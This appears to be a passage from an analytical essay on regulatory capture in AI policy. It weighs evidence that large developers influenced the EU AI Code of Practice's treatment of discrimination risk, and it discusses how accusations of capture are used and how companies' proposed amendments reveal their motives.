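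**Access.** After an investigation, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accused Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI of having privileged access to the drafting of the EU AI Code of Practice, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, similarly said the Commission was giving a few leading US companies special access in the final weeks. The campaign groups also took concerns about conflicts of interest to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reports that they accused the Commission of failing to respond.

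The Commission had announced at the start that it would invite model providers to separate workshops with the experts, because the Code was mainly addressed to them. The AI Act supports this arrangement by allowing the AI Office to invite all providers to help draw up codes of practice and giving civil society a supporting role. Unequal access was therefore part of the published design. Separate meetings make sense for questions only developers can answer, such as how long a test takes, but they are harder to justify for deciding which dangers the Code should cover, because developers have no special authority on that question.

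Companies complained about the opposite bias, that the process favoured their opponents. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper filed in the German parliament's register, describes the working groups as led by members of civil society and warns that the Code could contain "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

One of the most disputed changes to the Code concerned discrimination. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies would have to assess. The third draft, in March 2025, moved it to a list of further risks for them to consider. The final Code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, requires them to assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.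 They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each provider largely decides for itself whether its model poses any. Birhane and colleagues say that each stage of drafting diluted the Code and that protections for human rights ended up optional.

**The public interest.** Carpenter's suggestion to judge an agency by the intent of the statute works better here than for a new law, because the AI Act came before the Code. The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so making discrimination assessments optional seems to depart from what legislators wanted. The drafters can reasonably point out that the same definition covers only risks specific to the most capable models, and that much weaker models can discriminate too. On that reading, discrimination never belonged on the compulsory list, and other parts of EU law should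 deal with it.

**Movement towards the industry.** Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that Meta, in a confidential paper in early 2025, called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. A company with that complaint would want a shorter compulsory list, but the complaint is so general that almost any cut would have fitted it. A request that named discrimination would be much better evidence.

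The industry also lost on some points. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that technology businesses pressed for a delay in enforcing the Act and that the Commission refused at the time. The duties for general-purpose models then began on schedule. According to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, the final Code also kept five copyright measures, including a commitment by signatories to respect website owners' reservations of rights when collecting data. Meta refused to sign. These defeats show that developers did not dictate the text, but they may still have influenced particular provisions.

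**The cause.** At least four explanations fit the change to the list of risks.

| Explanation | What fits it | What would strongly support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure from developers | Meta attacked the second draft, and the compulsory list shrank in the third | A company's request to remove discrimination, followed by matching changes |
| Legal caution | The Code may not add to the Act's obligations | Legal advice to shorten the list, written before the companies complained |
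| Pressure from the US government | The US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission against the Code | A letter or meeting before March 2025 that raised this provision |
| The need for signatures | The Code is voluntary, so it achieves little if few companies sign | Drafters' notes that weigh the provision against companies' willingness to sign |

*Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported on the American letter at the end of April, more than a month after the third draft, so the letter more naturally explains later changes than this one. Whether it supports a charge of capture also depends on who was behind it. If developers asked for the letter, they used their government as another route to the Commission. If the US government acted for its own reasons, the letter was foreign pressure but not regulatory capture.

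The need for signatures gave companies some power without any lobbying. A day after publication, Meta and Google had not decided whether to sign and OpenAI was still studying the text, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*. Drafters who wanted a widely used Code had to consider what such companies would accept. The companies' bargaining power was limited, however, because a company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* reports that several of the largest companies did sign. Their signatures don't help settle whether the Code was captured, since companies might sign either a captured code or one that is simply workable.

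The order of events is weak evidence as well. Suppose someone thinks that developers' pressure and legal caution are equally likely to have been the main cause. If developers' pressure was the cause, there might be a 90 percent chance of seeing a public or leaked complaint before the change. If it was legal caution, the chance might still be 60 percent, because companies complain about most drafts. The complaint then raises the probability of developers' pressure only from 50 to 60 percent:

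0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6.

An internal record might show that the drafters adopted a company's wording against their lawyers' advice. If such a record had a 30 percent chance of existing under pressure from developers and a 2 percent chance under legal caution, finding it would raise the probability of pressure to about 96 percent. Investigators would learn far more from one such record than from another dozen complaints.

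The charge against the Code is therefore plausible but unproven. The evidence of unequal access is strong, and the loss to the public is arguable. The weakest part is the causal link between the companies' pressure and the change on discrimination. If there was capture, it was probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, since the Code still commits signatories whose models pose systemic risk to assess some of the most serious dangers. The Commission could make the question much easier to answer by publishing the companies' submissions alongside the drafters' reasons for each important deletion.

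### Capture as an accusation

People on both sides of a dispute have reasons to allege capture before they have this kind of evidence. Coglianese observes that the left tends to see capture in weak laws and lax enforcement, and the right in strict laws that burden small businesses and new competitors. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* reports that interest groups that achieved fewer of their goals at the US Food and Drug Administration were more likely to call the process captured, which provides some support for the suspicion that losing encourages the accusation. The losers may sometimes have been right, since an industry that captures an agency also defeats other groups, but the pattern makes an accusation by itself poor evidence of capture.

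Companies also make accusations of capture. Wei and colleagues doubt that some corporate warnings about capture in AI policy are sincere, because the warnings serve the companies' own interests. They also caution that allegations made during a debate can do harm, citing research on Boston, where the claim that regulators were captured helped to legitimise the deregulation of taxis and ride-hailing. A developer that wants no safety rules could similarly describe every proposal as a favour to its largest competitor.

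Reiss (2012) would replace this "name calling" with research on when close relations between regulators and industry help the public and when they harm it. Her proposal suits frontier AI, because officials who cut off contact with developers to avoid suspicion would lose information they need. It doesn't remove the need to identify capture, however, because some close relationships will harm the public and officials will have to explain why.

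An accusation of capture can do good even when the evidence for it is imperfect. Wallach notes that theories of capture in the 1970s contained poor history and exaggerated claims, yet helped persuade politicians of both American parties to remove controls on airlines, trucking and telephones. Some heads of the criticised commissions came to agree with their critics and began the reforms themselves. Flights and phone calls then became cheaper. The accusation worked well because the remedy, more competition, addressed a demonstrable loss to consumers, which mattered more than proof of the industry's intentions.

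People who think AI developers want rules as protection from rivals will usually recommend fewer rules, while those who think developers block rules will recommend stronger ones. If a legislature acts on the wrong accusation, it will add to the public's loss.

### When both accusations are true

An industry can oppose regulation at one time and seek it at another. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s, the industry fought it. In the 2000s Philip Morris lobbied for FDA regulation, and Congress authorised it in 2009. Wallach says this change is easy to explain as an attempt to make life harder for new competitors. A critic who looked at only one of these periods would have misjudged the industry.

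Companies can also want different rules, and a single company can seek a rule that is both too weak and hard on its rivals. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which would spare them new spending while competitors had to catch up.

Suppose a leading developer already spends $100 million a year on safety testing, a challenger spends $20 million, and the public would be best served by a law that required $150 million. The leader persuades legislators to require $100 million. Its own costs stay the same, the challenger has to spend another $80 million a year, and the public gets less protection than it should. Opponents of regulation would be right that the leader wanted the law and gained from it, and supporters would be right that the leader prevented a better one. The remedy would be a stricter law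 with some help for the challenger, such as shared public testing facilities, rather than repeal or a stricter law alone.

The two accusations conflict when they concern the same company and the same provision. Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 to remove penalties for unsafe practices that had not yet caused harm, so it cannot have been relying on those penalties to keep competitors out. The specific amendments a company requests are better evidence of its motives than its general support for "regulation", because companies with different motives request different amendments.

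| Proposed amendment | A developer that wants to exclude rivals | A developer that wants weak rules | A developer that wants effective safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an expensive test with a cheaper one that works as well | Opposes | Supports | Supports |
| Require more than the leading developers already do | Opposes, unless rivals would suffer much more | Opposes | Supports, if the added safety justifies the cost |
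| Remove a useful test for everyone | Opposes, if the test burdens rivals more | Supports | Opposes |

One row is not enough to identify a developer's motive. For example, a developer that supports the cheaper test might want either weak rules or effective ones, and its response to the stricter requirement would help show which. Companies have mixed motives, and their staff may disagree, so a consistent pattern over several bills would be more convincing than one vote or letter.

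The comparison also requires knowing what companies ask for in private. Wei and colleagues report that many people in the industry who support regulation publicly are much less supportive in private. Federal lobbying reports don't show this difference, because they don't have to say which side a company took. Congress could require companies to file the wording of every amendment they propose, so that outsiders could compare their requests with successive drafts of a bill. Companies might respond by making more requests orally or through trade associations, so the rule would have to cover associations and require a short written record of meetings.
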